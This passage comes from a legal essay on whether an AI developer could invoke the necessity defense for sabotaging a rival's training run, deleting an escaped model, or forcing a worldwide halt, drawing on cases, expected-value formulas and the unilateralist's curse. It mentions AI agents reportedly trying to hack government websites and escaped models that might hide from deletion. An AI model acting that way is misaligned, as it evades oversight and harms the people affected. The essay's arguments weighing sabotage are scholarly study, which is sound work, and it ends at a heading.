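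Judge Boochever laid down a rule for all "indirect civil disobedience", in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to, though he could have decided the case on its facts. The Tucson protesters did not object to the law against obstructing a tax office and broke it only to send a message. Direct civil disobedience means breaking the law one objects to, as civil rights protesters did when they sat at segregated lunch counters. It also includes stopping a law from being carried out in a particular case where a specific harm would follow. Boochever imagined a city council that orders a suspected carcinogen put into the drinking water. Protesters who blocked the delivery would themselves prevent the contamination.

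He concluded that indirect protest can never satisfy the necessity test because it fails three requirements. On the balance of harms, he reasoned that the protesters' real target was a government policy, and that courts cannot treat the mere existence of a validly adopted policy as a harm. On causation, he pointed out that obstructing a tax office could not stop a killing in El Salvador unless Congress changed its mind. In the traditional cases, the illegal act prevents the harm by itself, as when somebody demolishes a house to make a firebreak. On alternatives, he held that petitioning Congress is always a lawful alternative, however unlikely to succeed, because Congress can always change a policy.

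The argument about alternatives is hard to reconcile with *Bailey*, under which an alternative must offer a chance of avoiding the harm. Boochever agreed that the law would not make a prisoner wait in a burning cell because someone might conceivably come to save him. He avoided the contradiction by describing the harm as the policy itself, which Congress could repeal. If he had described it as the deaths that would occur in El Salvador that week, a letter to Congress would have had little chance of preventing them. Judge Fernandez agreed that Schoon should lose, but thought the circuit's earlier decisions prevented the court from ruling out the defense in every such case.

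A developer that disabled a competitor's training run would stop it directly, without having to change anyone's mind, much as blocking a delivery keeps the carcinogen out of the water. The developer would therefore fall outside Boochever's rule and would have a better argument on causation than most protesters, including the Stop AI activists who stood trial over their protests at OpenAI's offices. But showing that sabotage would stop the run would not show that a lawful alternative, such as a phone call to the government, would have failed. Boochever conceded only that people who act against a concrete harm will not always have a political alternative, so the developer would still have to prove that it had none.

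Prosecutors might also try to describe the harm more broadly. In the worldwide-halt case, they could argue that the developer's real complaint is that governments allow companies to build advanced AI at all. Congress could change that policy, and under *Schoon* asking it to do so would count as a lawful alternative even if the request was hopeless.

### When petitions have failed

Washington State's courts are more sympathetic to people who have tried lawful means without success. In October 2016, the climate activist Kenneth Ward cut a padlock at a Kinder Morgan pipeline facility and closed a valve, which stopped Canadian tar sands oil from reaching refineries in two counties. Other activists closed valves in North Dakota, Montana and Minnesota at the same time. The trial judge excluded all evidence of necessity. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and a second convicted Ward of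 burglary.

In *State of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals granted Ward a new trial. Under the test it applied, a defendant can show that he had tried the lawful alternative, that he had no time to try it, or that a history of futile attempts had shown it to be an illusion. The test came from the case of Parker, who carried a gun illegally because the people who had shot him were still at large. Parker lost because he had never called the police. Ward had spent more than 40 years in environmental campaigns, most of which he said had failed, and he had experts ready to testify that the fossil fuel industry's political influence made the usual legal routes useless. The court held that a jury should decide whether he was right.

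The Washington Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021) concerned George Taylor, a minister who stood on railroad tracks in Spokane to protest coal and oil trains. He had written to both of his senators, delivered petitions, lobbied the city council and worked on a ballot initiative. A lower court had refused him the necessity defense, reasoning that there are always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying a constitutional law. Justice Owens replied that the law against trespassing is constitutional, but nobody would expect a hiker who trespasses to escape a snowstorm to have lobbied for an exemption first. She wrote that an alternative is reasonable only if it would be effective, and that a jury should decide that question when the evidence leaves it open.

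These decisions gave Ward and Taylor the right to put their evidence before a jury, but did not establish that either man was justified. The Washington rule fits *Bailey* better than *Schoon* does, but it has a weakness, because petitions fail for different reasons. Officials may act too slowly, never look at the evidence, or look at it carefully and disagree. In *Schoon*, the Ninth Circuit recalled an earlier defendant, a missile protester whose views the majority had legitimately rejected. If losing a political argument made politics an unreasonable alternative, the losing side of every serious dispute could claim to have run out of lawful options. The Washington rule is most convincing when the lawful route failed for reasons unrelated to the merits, for instance because no official could act in time.

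A developer would need a record like Ward's, but concerning the specific danger it acted to prevent. Years of campaigning for AI laws would be weak evidence of whether officials would have stopped a particular training run that nobody had told them about. On that point the developer would be in Parker's position. It would also have better access to officials than Ward and Taylor had, since the head of a leading AI company can usually get a meeting with a senator. If the company had spent money lobbying against AI regulation, prosecutors would remind the jury that it had helped make the lawful route fail. Washington's rule applies only to Washington crimes, so on federal computer charges the developer would have to satisfy *Bailey* and *Schoon*.

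### What a developer could lawfully do in late 2026

A developer that feared a catastrophe in late 2026 could stop its own work, warn governments, publish its evidence, support whistleblowers or ask a court for an injunction. These options differ in how quickly they take effect and whether they can compel others to act.

The developer's fastest lawful alternative is to stop its own work, since it needs nobody's permission. Stopping removes one possible source of the danger but has no effect on a competitor's training run or on a copy that has already escaped. A jury would still want to know whether the developer had done it. A company would have trouble persuading anyone that it was choosing the lesser evil if it claimed that such systems could kill everyone and sabotaged a rival's, but kept training its own.

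Warning the government is nearly as fast, and officials may be able to compel a competitor to stop. In a recent example, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before disclosing them publicly, the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries on December 2, when it called for a faster move to newer encryption standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

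The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can get officials to listen, but weaker evidence of how fast they act, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Their request was also fairly easy to grant, since the replacement standards already existed, the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and officials didn't have to shut down a competitor. A developer that reported a dangerous training run would be asking officials to halt another company's most valuable project, perhaps on the word of its main rival. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that President Trump had so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he had said he was open to more guardrails. Congress had not regulated the technology, but Swenson thought this might change after the Democrats' victory in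 the midterm elections. New AI laws would give developers another lawful route, but could also give courts a reason to refuse the defense.

Even a refusal would help the developer later by giving it a record of a specific warning that failed. If an official instead asked for its help, the developer might no longer need the necessity defense.

Publishing the evidence takes minutes but forces nobody to act. It could embarrass a competitor into pausing, or bring in regulators and investors who had not heard of the problem. It could also spread dangerous knowledge, which is presumably why Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish their methods. A developer that suspects a rival's system may also have little to publish, since the best evidence is inside the rival's offices.

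Whistleblowers could fill that gap. The developer could pay for their lawyers, put them in touch with regulators and release its own employees from confidentiality agreements. The developer could not safely ask a competitor's staff to hand over trade secrets, and it cannot control when anyone comes forward. A whistleblower's account would mainly make a warning or a lawsuit more persuasive.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and judges can punish a company that disobeys. It is the only one of these options that could force a competitor to stop without the executive branch's cooperation. Parties in two cases have already asked for an injunction.

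Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the earlier request on September 28, 2026, in the Highlands County circuit court, as part of the state's June lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Uthmeier wants a temporary injunction that would prevent OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He cited the Hugging Face breach, attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites, and the company's own statements in favor of slowing down. He wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" and invited Altman to join the request. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December.

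The other case began on November 12, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that developing superintelligence is one of several unlawful business practices. A day after they filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling since.

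More than two months after Florida's motion, nobody seems to have obtained an order. A developer that expected a dangerous system within weeks could fairly argue that litigation is too slow. But judges can issue temporary restraining orders within days, and a court would ask whether the developer had applied for one. If a judge had heard the evidence and refused, the developer could prove that it had tried, but the prosecution could point out that a judge had already found the evidence of danger too weak.

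The developer might also lack standing, the right to bring the case. Federal courts require a direct and concrete injury, and a risk that everyone on Earth shares may not qualify. Lacking standing may not help the developer show that there was no legal alternative. In *Schoon*, the Ninth Circuit repeated an earlier ruling that protesters may not use the necessity defense as a "back door" to attack government programs that they have no standing to challenge. This reasoning has less force when the target is a private company's training run.

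The developer has a simpler alternative in the escaped-model case. It could ask the owners of the computers to delete the copy or to let the developer delete it, and it could ask the companies that host the machines to shut them off. The government could also seek a court's approval to act without the owners, as the FBI did in April 2021 to remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers that ran Microsoft's email server software. These options work well if the copy is on three known machines. If it is on thousands and spreading by the hour, the developer's argument that it had no time to try them is perhaps the strongest in any of the three cases. The developer would still be wise to call the authorities while it worked, since a phone call would not slow it down.

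### Whether the act would prevent the catastrophe

The federal test requires a defendant to have reasonably expected a direct causal link between the crime and the prevention of the harm. The crime need not have succeeded, but a developer that could foresee its plan failing would not meet the test. A plan to sabotage competitors could fail because competitors, unlike a natural hazard such as a snowstorm, can respond to it.

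In the rival-run case, the competitor's most obvious response is to start the run again. Companies normally save copies of a model at intervals during training, so the competitor might lose only the work since the last copy. Even if it lost every copy, it would still have its staff, its methods and probably its money, and it would guard the next run more carefully. Other companies would also carry on. If Yudkowsky is right that several groups will be able to build a dangerous system soon after the first, stopping one of them would do very little to prevent a catastrophe.

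The act could also make the danger worse. The competitor might retaliate against the developer's own systems or skip safety tests to make up for lost time. Companies that had shared safety research might stop trusting one another. If the data center were abroad, its government might mistake the sabotage for an attack by the United States and speed up its own program. A reasonable developer would foresee that these reactions were possible, and the prosecution would ask what the developer had planned to do about them.

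Anthropic and OpenAI defended their own research on cryptography in a joint statement that cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Defending research is different from sabotage, but a prosecutor could still read the passage to a jury if either company ever claimed to have prevented a catastrophe by stopping someone else's work.

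The developer's best answer is that even a delay is worth having. Ward similarly argued that temporarily closing the pipeline at least prevented the harm from the oil that would have flowed in that time. The Washington Court of Appeals agreed that his act was more than symbolic, because he had physically stopped a particularly harmful kind of oil. The judges wrote that the effect would have been too small to count if he had been protesting global warming as a whole. Washington law also requires only that the defendant was trying to "avoid or minimize" a harm, which is easier to show than prevention. The harm from oil grows with every barrel, so each hour of closure prevents a little of it. But an AI catastrophe would be a single event, and delaying a training run by a month might only delay the catastrophe by a month.

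A delay would do more good if somebody used the time to remove the danger. The developer could argue that governments would use it to pass laws, but that would weaken its claim to have acted directly because, as in *Schoon*, the harm would end only if other people made a further decision. The developer would also have to explain why governments that would act if they had another year would not respond to a warning now. It could answer that a legislature can be willing but slow, but it could not then consistently tell the jury that officials would never listen. The developer could avoid this problem by arguing that its own researchers would use the time to find a way of controlling such systems. The prosecution would then point out that the developer had gained a year's lead over its competitor.

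Causation is easiest to prove in the escaped-model case, if the developer knows where every copy is. Deleting a copy immediately ends the danger from it, and no competitor has a reason to restore it. But if the developer missed one, it could spread again, and a capable system might respond to the deletions by hiding better. The developer would need evidence that it could find all the copies, or enough of them to make the danger much smaller.

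The worldwide halt would stop every rival at once, so it avoids the objection that other companies would carry on. But its effects might not last, because chip factories could replace the hardware. Governments would probably protect the new data centers with soldiers and treat the developer as an enemy. To keep the danger from returning, the developer would have to keep disabling new hardware for years, and each year it would have a harder time claiming that it had no time to try anything lawful.

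## Weighing an uncertain catastrophe against a certain harm

A developer with no lawful alternative left would still have to prove proportionality, meaning that the harm it averted outweighed the harm it did. A hiker who breaks into a cabin in a snowstorm can prove this easily, because a life is worth more than a lock and the hiker would probably have died outside. The developer would be certain to harm its victims, while the catastrophe it feared might never have happened. But with billions of lives at stake, even a tiny chance of catastrophe can seem to outweigh almost any crime.

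### Values and facts

Courts do not let defendants decide which values matter most. In 1977, protesters who thought nuclear power was dangerous blocked the entrance to a Vermont power station. Concurring in *State v. Warshow* (1979), which denied them the necessity defense, Justice Hill wrote that the law cannot leave the balancing of values to "the private judgment of the actor". The *Maine Revised Statutes* require courts to weigh the harms by "ordinary standards of reasonableness", and do not allow a defense based on the claim that the law itself is immoral or unwise. The Model Penal Code also leaves the ranking of values to the court, but according to *§ 22.05 Model Penal Code* (2022), a section of a criminal law textbook from Carolina Academic Press, the Code does not settle whether the judge or the jury should weigh the harms. If the judge does, a developer could lose on proportionality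 before a jury heard any of its evidence.

A defendant's own view counts for more on the facts than on whether the harm was proportionate. In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), a father had killed his severely disabled daughter, he said to spare her pain. The Supreme Court of Canada judged proportionality objectively, treating the gravity of his act as "a matter of community standards infused with constitutional considerations" (quoted on WikiEducator, a site for teaching materials). It considered the defendant's view of the circumstances only as far as that view was reasonable. The court noted an English judge's fear that a looser or purely subjective test would make necessity "simply a mask for anarchy".

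This division of labor works well when a defendant has unusual values, such as a belief that old trees matter more than people. It would settle little in an AI case, because nearly everyone agrees that human extinction is worse than the loss of a training run. The outcome would depend on the developer's beliefs about how likely the catastrophe was and how much the crime would reduce the risk.

### Honest but careless mistakes

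Suppose a developer reads a leaked report that a competitor's new model has tried to escape, and disables the competitor's training run that night. An hour's checking would have shown that the report was about a different model. The developer honestly believed it was preventing a catastrophe, but it was careless not to check.

Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, the developer could keep the defense against a charge of deliberately damaging the competitor's data, because its mistake was honest. In California, the defense would fail against every charge, because the state Judicial Council's instruction requires that a reasonable person would have shared the belief.

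The Code's rule matches the crime to the fault. It would be odd to convict someone who carelessly misjudged a danger of the same crime as someone who knew there was none. But the rule assumes that the crime has a lesser version for careless conduct. Homicide has one, but if a legislature punishes only deliberate damage to data, the careless developer might not be guilty of anything.

Some legislatures have found the rule too generous. Hawaii copied it word for word but then wrote a "reasonable man standard" into its general definitions. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302*, negligence now appears to defeat the defense even for crimes that require intent. Maine has kept the Code's rule. Federal courts require reasonable beliefs, and Hoffheimer found that most American jurisdictions never enacted the Code's text. Few careless developers could therefore rely on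 the Code's rule.

The standard of reasonableness may depend on who the defendant is. In *People v. Gray*, a New York court asked what a reasonable person with the defendant's "background and experiences" would have concluded. For a developer, that person might be an experienced AI researcher. This would help the developer prove that it reasonably feared a catastrophe, since some prominent researchers fear one. But it would also raise the standard of care, because an expert should know how to check a leaked report. The developer would also have to show that an expert could reasonably have expected sabotage to reduce the risk, and it could cite much less expert opinion on that question.

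### The comparison as a formula

A simple inequality expresses the weighing. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the developer does nothing, p₁ the probability if it acts and the act goes as planned, and C the size of the catastrophe. H is the harm that the act is certain to do. The act may also misfire, with probability q, and M is the additional harm if it does, compared with an act that goes as planned. On this test the act is proportionate if

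(p₀ − p₁) × C > H + q × M

The weighing compares two quantities. The first is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the lawbreaking achieves, multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. The second is the certain harm the lawbreaking causes plus the expected harm from its misfiring.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. An act that cut its probability from 10 percent to 8 percent would save 0.02 × 8 billion, or 160 million, expected lives. This figure is an average, since the act would have a 2 percent chance of saving everyone and would otherwise make no difference. Now suppose the risk is only 0.01 percent and the act again removes one-fifth of it. The probability falls by 0.00002, and the act still saves 160,000 expected lives.

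Few crimes do enough harm to outweigh that many expected lives saved. If the developer's crime in the rival-run case cost the competitor a billion dollars, the loss would be $6,250 per expected life saved, even at the lower risk. If the worldwide halt killed 100,000 bystanders, the expected lives saved would still exceed the deaths by 60,000, though this comparison ignores any right the bystanders have not to be killed. An act would outweigh one certain death if it reduced the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in eight billion, and nobody can estimate a probability that precisely.

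Requiring the benefit to exceed the harm by a wide margin makes little difference. Delaware's choice-of-evils statute requires that the need to avoid the injury "clearly outweigh" the purpose of the broken law. Massachusetts requires that the crime avoid a harm that "far exceeds" the harm it causes, a rule the state's highest court repeated in *Commonwealth v. Hutchins* (1991). But even if a court demanded a benefit 100 times as large as the harm, the cut in risk from 10 percent to 8 percent could justify an act that killed 1.6 million people.

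The Model Penal Code may be even more favorable to the defendant, because its comparison of evils does not mention probability. Read literally, it would let a developer that feared a 0.01 percent risk of human extinction weigh all 8 billion lives against the harm it caused. Probability would matter only to whether the act was "necessary" and whether the developer was careless in believing that it was.

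Courts therefore have to rely mainly on the other requirements to screen necessity claims. The size of a catastrophe does not make it imminent, remove a lawful alternative or show that sabotage would work. A developer that never called a regulator loses the defense, however many lives it feared for, because it did not try a lawful alternative.

The defense can still fail at the weighing stage if the act might backfire. Suppose an act of sabotage has a three-in-four chance of cutting the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent, and a one-in-four chance of provoking a reckless race that raises it to 16 percent. In a world of 8 billion people, success would prevent 160 million expected deaths and backfiring would add 480 million. Weighted by their probabilities, both come to 120 million, so the act has no net expected benefit to set against the competitor's losses. When the stakes are this large,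 the certain harm matters much less than whether the act lowers or raises the risk. A developer could easily get this wrong, because it would have to predict how its competitors and several governments would respond.

The escaped-model case avoids most of these difficulties. Deleting an unwanted program does its host very little harm, and the program's unauthorized use of the computer is a harm a jury can see. The developer could probably show that deletion was the lesser harm without asking the jury to weigh a small chance of 8 billion deaths.

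### Ways to limit the weighing

One response is to discount speculative probabilities. An insurer can base a 0.01 percent estimate of a house burning down on records of many thousands of houses, whereas a developer's 0.01 percent estimate of human extinction rests on arguments, and another researcher might defend a figure a thousand times higher or lower. A court could reasonably give the developer's estimate less weight. But discounting alone does not solve the problem, because so many lives are at stake. Even if a court cut the estimate by 99 percent, the remaining risk to 8 billion people would equal 8,000 expected deaths, far more than enough to justify disabling a training run.

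Another response is to disregard any danger below a minimum probability. Some judges have come close to this by refusing to consider disputed dangers. Hill wrote that necessity deals with "obvious and generally recognized harms". *State v. Dorsey*, a 1978 New Hampshire decision he cited, limits the defense to dangers that ordinary people can see for themselves and that nobody disputes. Hawaii's commentary tolerates more uncertainty, pointing out that a person who sees a raised knife can never be sure it will fall. It says the law must accept necessity where there is "a high degree of probability" of disaster, but does not say whether a lower probability could be enough.

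A minimum probability would exclude the 0.01 percent case, but it would be partly arbitrary, because whether a danger meets it depends on how a court divides up the danger. If each of 100 training runs had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, every run would fall below a minimum of 1 percent, yet the chance that at least one did would be about 9.5 percent. A minimum would also favor overconfident defendants, since a developer that was sure of disaster would meet it and a cautious one that estimated the risk at half a percent would not. Courts would therefore need to combine the minimum with a requirement that the defendant's belief be reasonable.

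A court could also count the harm of private lawbreaking itself. The Massachusetts court did something like this in *Commonwealth v. Hutchins*, where the defendant had grown marijuana to treat his medical symptoms. It weighed his relief against "the potential harm to the public" if it declared that the law might not punish such conduct. The dissent called this "speculative judicial fact finding", and it had a point, since the majority was guessing at the effects of a ruling it had not made. Still, it is sensible to consider those effects, because the next defendant can learn from an acquittal what the law will tolerate.

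If lawbreaking only weakens respect for property and the courts, 160 million expected lives will outweigh that harm too. The harm from lawbreaking can matter as much as the catastrophe only if it makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by encouraging other developers to act on mistaken beliefs.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a reason to expect a group of well-meaning people to take harmful steps too often when any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member relies on his own judgment, the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits.

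The problem has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has often paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

In the model, N agents consider an act whose true value is V*, which is negative, so nobody should do it. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and an agent acts if his estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of making that mistake, the probability that at least one acts is

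P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it must sabotage the others, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one acts. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 percent.

In another of the paper's examples, the errors follow a normal distribution and the act is as harmful as a typical error is large. One agent would act wrongly about 16 percent of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. Nobody in the model is selfish, biased or unusually careless. As the group grows, the average of its estimates becomes more reliable, but whether anybody acts depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less reliable.

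One of the paper's historical examples is close to the rival-run case. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed other scientists were finding the same thing, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea. Bostrom and colleagues credit this with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

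The unilateralist's curse is a problem for courts that rely on reasonable belief, because all five developers may have reasoned well, but the jury would see only the one that acted. If the other four had seen the same evidence and decided not to act, their testimony would be some of the best evidence that the defendant was wrong, and prosecutors should call them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to act alone less readily, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it:

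- **Shared deliberation.** The agents pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, and some information is dangerous to share. People may also still disagree after they have heard everything.
- **Discounting one's own estimate.** Each agent asks what the act would be worth if he turned out to be the most optimistic of the group. In the paper's main example, an agent acting alone should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should wait until the estimate exceeds 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and with four, until it equals a full typical error.
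- **Deference.** The agents keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the law, to an institution or to a vote. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought".

American microbiologists showed a form of deference in 1974 by agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They resumed the research after a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for it in February 1975.

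Requiring a majority vote among the five developers would be much safer if the act were harmful. The chance that three or more would make the same mistake is under 1 percent, compared with a 41 percent chance that at least one would if any of them could act alone. But a vote also makes it easier to miss an act that is needed. If each developer has an even chance of recognizing a real emergency, the chance that somebody acts is 97 percent when any one of them may act, but only 50 percent when they need a majority. Whether the vote is worth having depends on how often such emergencies are real. Someone who thinks one is almost certainly coming will regard missed emergencies as far worse than false alarms.

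Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act may exclude people who thought the act was wrong and so never acquired the means to do it. An AI company that refused to prepare for sabotage, for example, would have no vote. Millions of others would bear the consequences without a vote. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because the country most favorable to the act is the most likely to allow it.

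The main objection to the principle is that many admired historical figures acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that unilateral action does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. They add that even if acting alone has done good overall, that may be because other pressures made people too timid. Fear of prison is one such pressure on an AI developer, and a generous necessity defense would weaken it, leaving less to offset the curse.

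The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for AI companies. Their researchers read the same papers and often move from one company to another, so the companies may make the same mistakes. If all five developers always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrongful act would be 10 percent instead of 41 percent. But a vote among them would then be useless, because all five would vote for the wrongful act.

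A developer could also use the argument against its competitor. Training a system that might escape control affects everyone, and the company most likely to do it is the one that most underestimates the danger. Bostrom and colleagues note that a single agent can also spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation, as one company could spoil an industry-wide pause. This is a good reason to take such decisions away from individual companies, but a weak reason to let one company stop the others, since that company could be wrong about the need to stop them.

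### The effects of planning a pivotal act

The curse concerns what happens when somebody acts, but the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a company can do harm merely by intending to act. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) criticizes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. The argument, which is much like Yudkowsky's, is that some other group will eventually build an unsafe AI, so the first group to build a safe one should use it to shut down all the others by force.

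Critch accepts the premise but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because the leading company need not do everything itself. Before it had such a powerful system, it would probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those people could then help bring in regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI's report to the US government about weak cryptography was a partial example, though it asked for much less than shutting down a competitor.

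Meanwhile, the plan would do damage. The company would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and those recruits would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or trust new colleagues. Departing employees would tell competitors about the plan. The competitors would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would rush to get ahead and take more risks. If the company gained a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anybody could stop them. Critch thinks that humanity should have a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but that someone other than AI developers should build it.

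A court will miss this harm if it applies the formula only from the moment of the act. Suppose a company's plan leaks and the resulting race raises the risk of catastrophe from 8 percent to 10 percent. The company then carries out its plan and brings the risk back to 8 percent. A court that measures from the day of the act would credit the company with saving 160 million expected lives, even though the risk is no lower than when the company adopted the plan.

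Critch's predictions are plausible, but he bases them on his experience of how people and organizations behave and does not measure the effects. Companies also race for money and prestige, so it is hard to say how much a secret plan would add to the race. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposes an alternative, a "pivotal process" in which several governments and companies each make part of the change. He thinks this would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, but he does not promise that it would succeed.

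Yudkowsky, who believes that a pivotal act is necessary, replied in the comments on that post. Critch's example of a pivotal outcome was a worldwide network that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control it, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. This is a strong reply to the claim that a shared process would be gentle, but a weaker one to the claim that governments should be the ones to use force, since they have legal powers and some accountability that a company lacks.

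Another commenter argued that Critch's process might be "safer" only in a narrow sense. When the US Food and Drug Administration held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a cautious process might prevent a responsible company from causing a disaster, but a reckless one might then cause it a few months later. The commenter expected careful projects to already be slower than careless ones, and thought any unnecessary delay could be fatal.

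The reply succeeds if catastrophe is nearly certain without a pivotal act. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent might accept a plan that adds two percentage points of risk through racing if the act could later remove forty. At a risk of 10 percent, the act could remove ten points at most, and the same racing would offset a fifth of even that. Critch and Yudkowsky therefore disagree largely about how likely the slower routes are to fail. In most courts, a developer that relied on Yudkowsky's answer would have to show that a reasonable person could have been as pessimistic.

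## When the act harms or kills innocent people

Courts have rarely let a defendant justify a killing by the number of lives it was expected to save. A worldwide halt to AI that killed 100,000 bystanders could save more lives than that in expectation, but this comparison ignores who dies and how. A hiker caught in a deadly storm may break a stranger's lock to get shelter, but may not kill the stranger for the only coat they have, even if each needs it to survive.

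### The lifeboat cases

*Homicide by Necessity* (Cohan, 2006) states that the necessity defense is available for virtually every crime, even treason, but almost never for intentional killing. The best-known authority is *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, decided by the High Court of England and Wales in December 1884. That July, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, adrift in an open boat after their yacht sank, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, and fed on his body until a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that they would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was weaker, was likely to have died before them.

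Lord Coleridge, the chief justice, held that this was murder. He read the older legal writers as accepting necessity as a reason for killing only in self-defense, and Parker had attacked nobody. Coleridge denied that people always have a right to preserve their own lives, since soldiers and ships' captains sometimes have a duty to die. He also asked who should judge such a necessity, and how anyone could compare the value of lives. The men who decided that somebody had to die stood to benefit, and they chose the weakest person in the boat. They also could not know that killing him would help, since his death would have been pointless if a ship had come the next day or had never come at all.

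Another judge, Justice Grove, added that if no ship came, the sailors' argument would also justify killing the weakest survivor again and again until only one was left. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

Coleridge's comparison with soldiers is weaker than his question about who should judge whether killing is necessary. *Slaughter of the Innocents* (Lyons, 2013) recounts the criminal law scholar Glanville Williams's point that the comparison is irrelevant because the sailors would not have died for anyone if they had starved. The question of who should judge also applies to AI developers. A developer's directors would decide that a catastrophe was coming and that strangers had to die to prevent it. Like the sailors, the directors would be among the people saved, but they would not pick out a victim as the sailors did.

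In the main American case, *United States v. Holmes* (1842), the killings saved more lives than they took. The *William Brown*, a ship carrying emigrants to Philadelphia, hit ice off Newfoundland, and about forty people crowded into a leaking longboat. When the sea rose the next night, the crew began throwing passengers overboard without drawing lots. They killed sixteen people, including two men they found hiding the following morning, shortly before a ship came into view. All nine crew members in the boat survived. A federal court in Philadelphia convicted one of them, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter.

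The Hawaii State Legislature takes the opposite view of such killings. Its commentary describes a "classic case" in which a crew threw passengers out of an overloaded boat, and concludes that Hawaii's statute would justify the act if the danger was imminent and the other conditions were met. The commentary assumes that all lives have equal value, so the larger number should be saved. It adds that people in this position will probably kill a few to save many whatever the penalty, so punishing them would deter nobody. This deterrence argument may hold for sailors in a sinking boat, but it is much less plausible for a company that has months to get legal advice.

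### Killing to save more lives

The Model Penal Code commentary likewise says that excluding homicide from the necessity defense would be "particularly unfortunate", because the law of homicide exists to protect life and a killing can sometimes serve that purpose. In one of its examples, a person breaches a dike to keep a flood from destroying a town, knowing that the water will drown the people on a farm. In another, a mountaineer is roped to a companion who has fallen over a precipice. He holds on as long as he can and then cuts the rope, which slightly hastens his companion's death but saves his own life. The commentary treats a net saving of lives as enough in such cases, provided that the choice of who should live was "not unfair".

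Few American courts have followed them. Lyons reports that the traditional rule still prevails, and some legislatures have written it into statute. According to Cohan, Missouri's necessity defense does not cover murder, and Kentucky's does not cover "an intentional homicide". Kentucky's penal code defines an intended result as the actor's conscious objective, so a developer that foresaw deaths without wanting them could argue that it had not killed intentionally and that the exclusion does not apply. Prosecutors could still charge it with murder for showing extreme indifference to human life.

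Necessity is easier to plead when the defendant took a risk that turned out badly. In *People v. Maher*, which Cohan describes, the defendant sped away from another driver who he feared was reaching for a weapon, and hit and killed a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that the jury should have considered whether the emergency justified his speeding. Maher did not expect to kill anyone, whereas the developer in the worldwide-halt case is sure that some people will die.

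Lyons suggests a compromise based on the principle of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed. It holds that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, but that causing a foreseen but unintended death can sometimes be justified. The defense would then be available to the person who breaches the dike, because the farmers' deaths do not help save the town, but not to Dudley and Stephens, who killed Parker to eat him. If courts adopted the proposal, the developer in the worldwide-halt case would have a better chance than under the traditional rule, though it would still have to prove the other elements of the defense.

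### The conjoined twins

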